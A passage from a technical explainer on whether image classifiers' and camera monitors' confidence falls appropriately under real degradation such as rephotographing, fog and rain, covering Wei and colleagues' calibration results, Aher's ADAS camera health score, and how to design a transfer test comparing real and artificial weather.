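Both measures in the table were taken before the picture was photographed again, so they don't show whether confidence falls on the new photograph. Wei and colleagues looked at this separately, using a confidence threshold that accepts 80% of clean pictures. In their example of one classifier under one print condition, 23.2% of the 500 pictures were still classified correctly but with confidence below the threshold. For only 0.6%, an accepted right answer became an accepted wrong one.

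Among the answers that stayed right, the probability of the right label fell by 26 points on average. The real damage clearly lowered confidence, but this figure leaves out the answers that became wrong, so it can't be compared with the fall in accuracy.

The researchers also corrected the confidence scores with a formula fitted on clean pictures. At a fixed threshold of 0.9, this lowered the error rate among accepted screen photographs from 7.9% to 5.4%. The correction kept answers in the same order of confidence, so the improvement came from accepting fewer of them. When the threshold was instead set to accept 80% of clean pictures, the correction changed no decisions.

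People have not yet checked the labels on the new photographs, and some of the worst photographs may no longer show the labeled object. A picture on a screen or on paper is also flat, so fog in front of it would not thicken with distance as it does on a road.

### Recognizing bad weather

Driving photographs include real weather. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, built a monitor for the cameras in driver-assistance systems. A small network looks at one image and estimates the severity *s_i*, from 0 to 1, of twelve kinds of degradation. These estimates combine into a health score:

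$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12}(1 - s_i)^{a_i}$$

The exponent *a_i* is larger for problems that Aher considers more dangerous. It is 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for a blocked lens, so at a severity of 0.5, fog alone gives a health score of 0.41 and a blocked lens alone gives 0.28.

Aher trained the network only on driving photographs with artificial effects, because real effects rarely come with severity labels. The training carried over to real fog, rain and snow in another collection, which the network recognized with a balanced accuracy of 84.2% without further training. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for each kind of weather, so a common kind doesn't dominate the result.

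A monitor can recognize fog without predicting which errors the car's object detector will make in it. The 84.2% compares the monitor's label with the weather, so it would be the same whether the detector had missed none of the vehicles or half of them. As with the blur detectors in the previous section, a low score in bad weather can be right on average without identifying any individual error.

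Aher's tests with artificial effects show how far the health score can diverge from accuracy. Aher used YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images, and counted a 20% relative drop in its accuracy as a failure. Seven of the twelve effects caused a failure, but the health score fell below the warning level of 0.8 for all twelve. The correlation between the health score and accuracy was −0.91 for defocus blur, so accuracy tended to rise as the health score fell, and only 0.25 for a blocked lens.

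For the seven effects that caused failures, the warning came an average of 0.47 before the failure on the severity scale. Part of this lead may come from a health score that is too low, since a monitor that warned about every image would have the longest lead. With image compression, the lead was 0.9, so the monitor must have warned at a severity of 0.1 or less. The formula gives a health of at least 0.92 there, and among the severities Aher tested, health would first drop below 0.8 at 0.3.

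The detector's average confidence correlated with its accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the health score on the effects that caused failures. Neither figure shows whether the score fell by the right amount. Aher acknowledges that the test on real weather doesn't calibrate the health score against real-world ground truth. That would require measuring visibility, dirt on the lens, light and the detector's performance together.

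### What a transfer test needs

A transfer test needs real photographs of the same scenes in several conditions, such as clear air, fog, rain and darkness. Each photograph needs a question with a known answer, and the tester measures the AI's accuracy and confidence in every condition.

Between visits to a real scene, a parked car may leave or a tree may lose its leaves, so someone has to check the label for each photograph. The camera should also stay the same. Tan showed a VLM two views of the same moment from each of 40 street panoramas, using simulated cameras with different fields of view. The VLM wrongly detected physical changes in 23 of the 40 pairs. After Tan converted the two views to nearly the same framing, it detected changes in only two.

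The tester should take two clear photographs of each scene on different days. Comparing the model's results on the two shows how much its answers and confidence vary without bad weather. The tester should also run all the photographs through the model in one session, because Tan sent identical requests two months apart and got ratings that differed by 0.58 points on average.

The next step is to apply the software effect to one of the clear photographs, at a strength that lowers accuracy as much as the real condition does. The tester can then compare how far confidence falls short in each case:

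$$\text{shortfall} = \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence}$$

Suppose real and artificial fog both lower accuracy by 15 points, while confidence falls by 12 points in real fog and by 5 in artificial fog. Confidence then falls 3 points too little in real fog and 10 too little in artificial fog, so the software test makes the score look worse than it is. If the numbers were reversed, the software test would hide most of the overconfidence. AUROC within each condition should be compared in the same way.

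Matching the fog by appearance, as Tan did, is also useful because it tests whether artificial fog that looks as thick as the real fog lowers the model's accuracy as much. Researchers can use the same photographs for both comparisons.

A test like this needs more images than one that uses only software effects. In Wei and colleagues' data, comparing the same picture before and after a software effect removed about two-thirds of the variance in the measured accuracy change. Under mild conditions, it removed about half for screen photographs and less than a third for prints. Suppose that in 100 scenes, real fog turns 20 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. The measured loss is 15 points, with a margin of about 9 points either way. With 500 scenes and the same rates, the margin is about 4 points.
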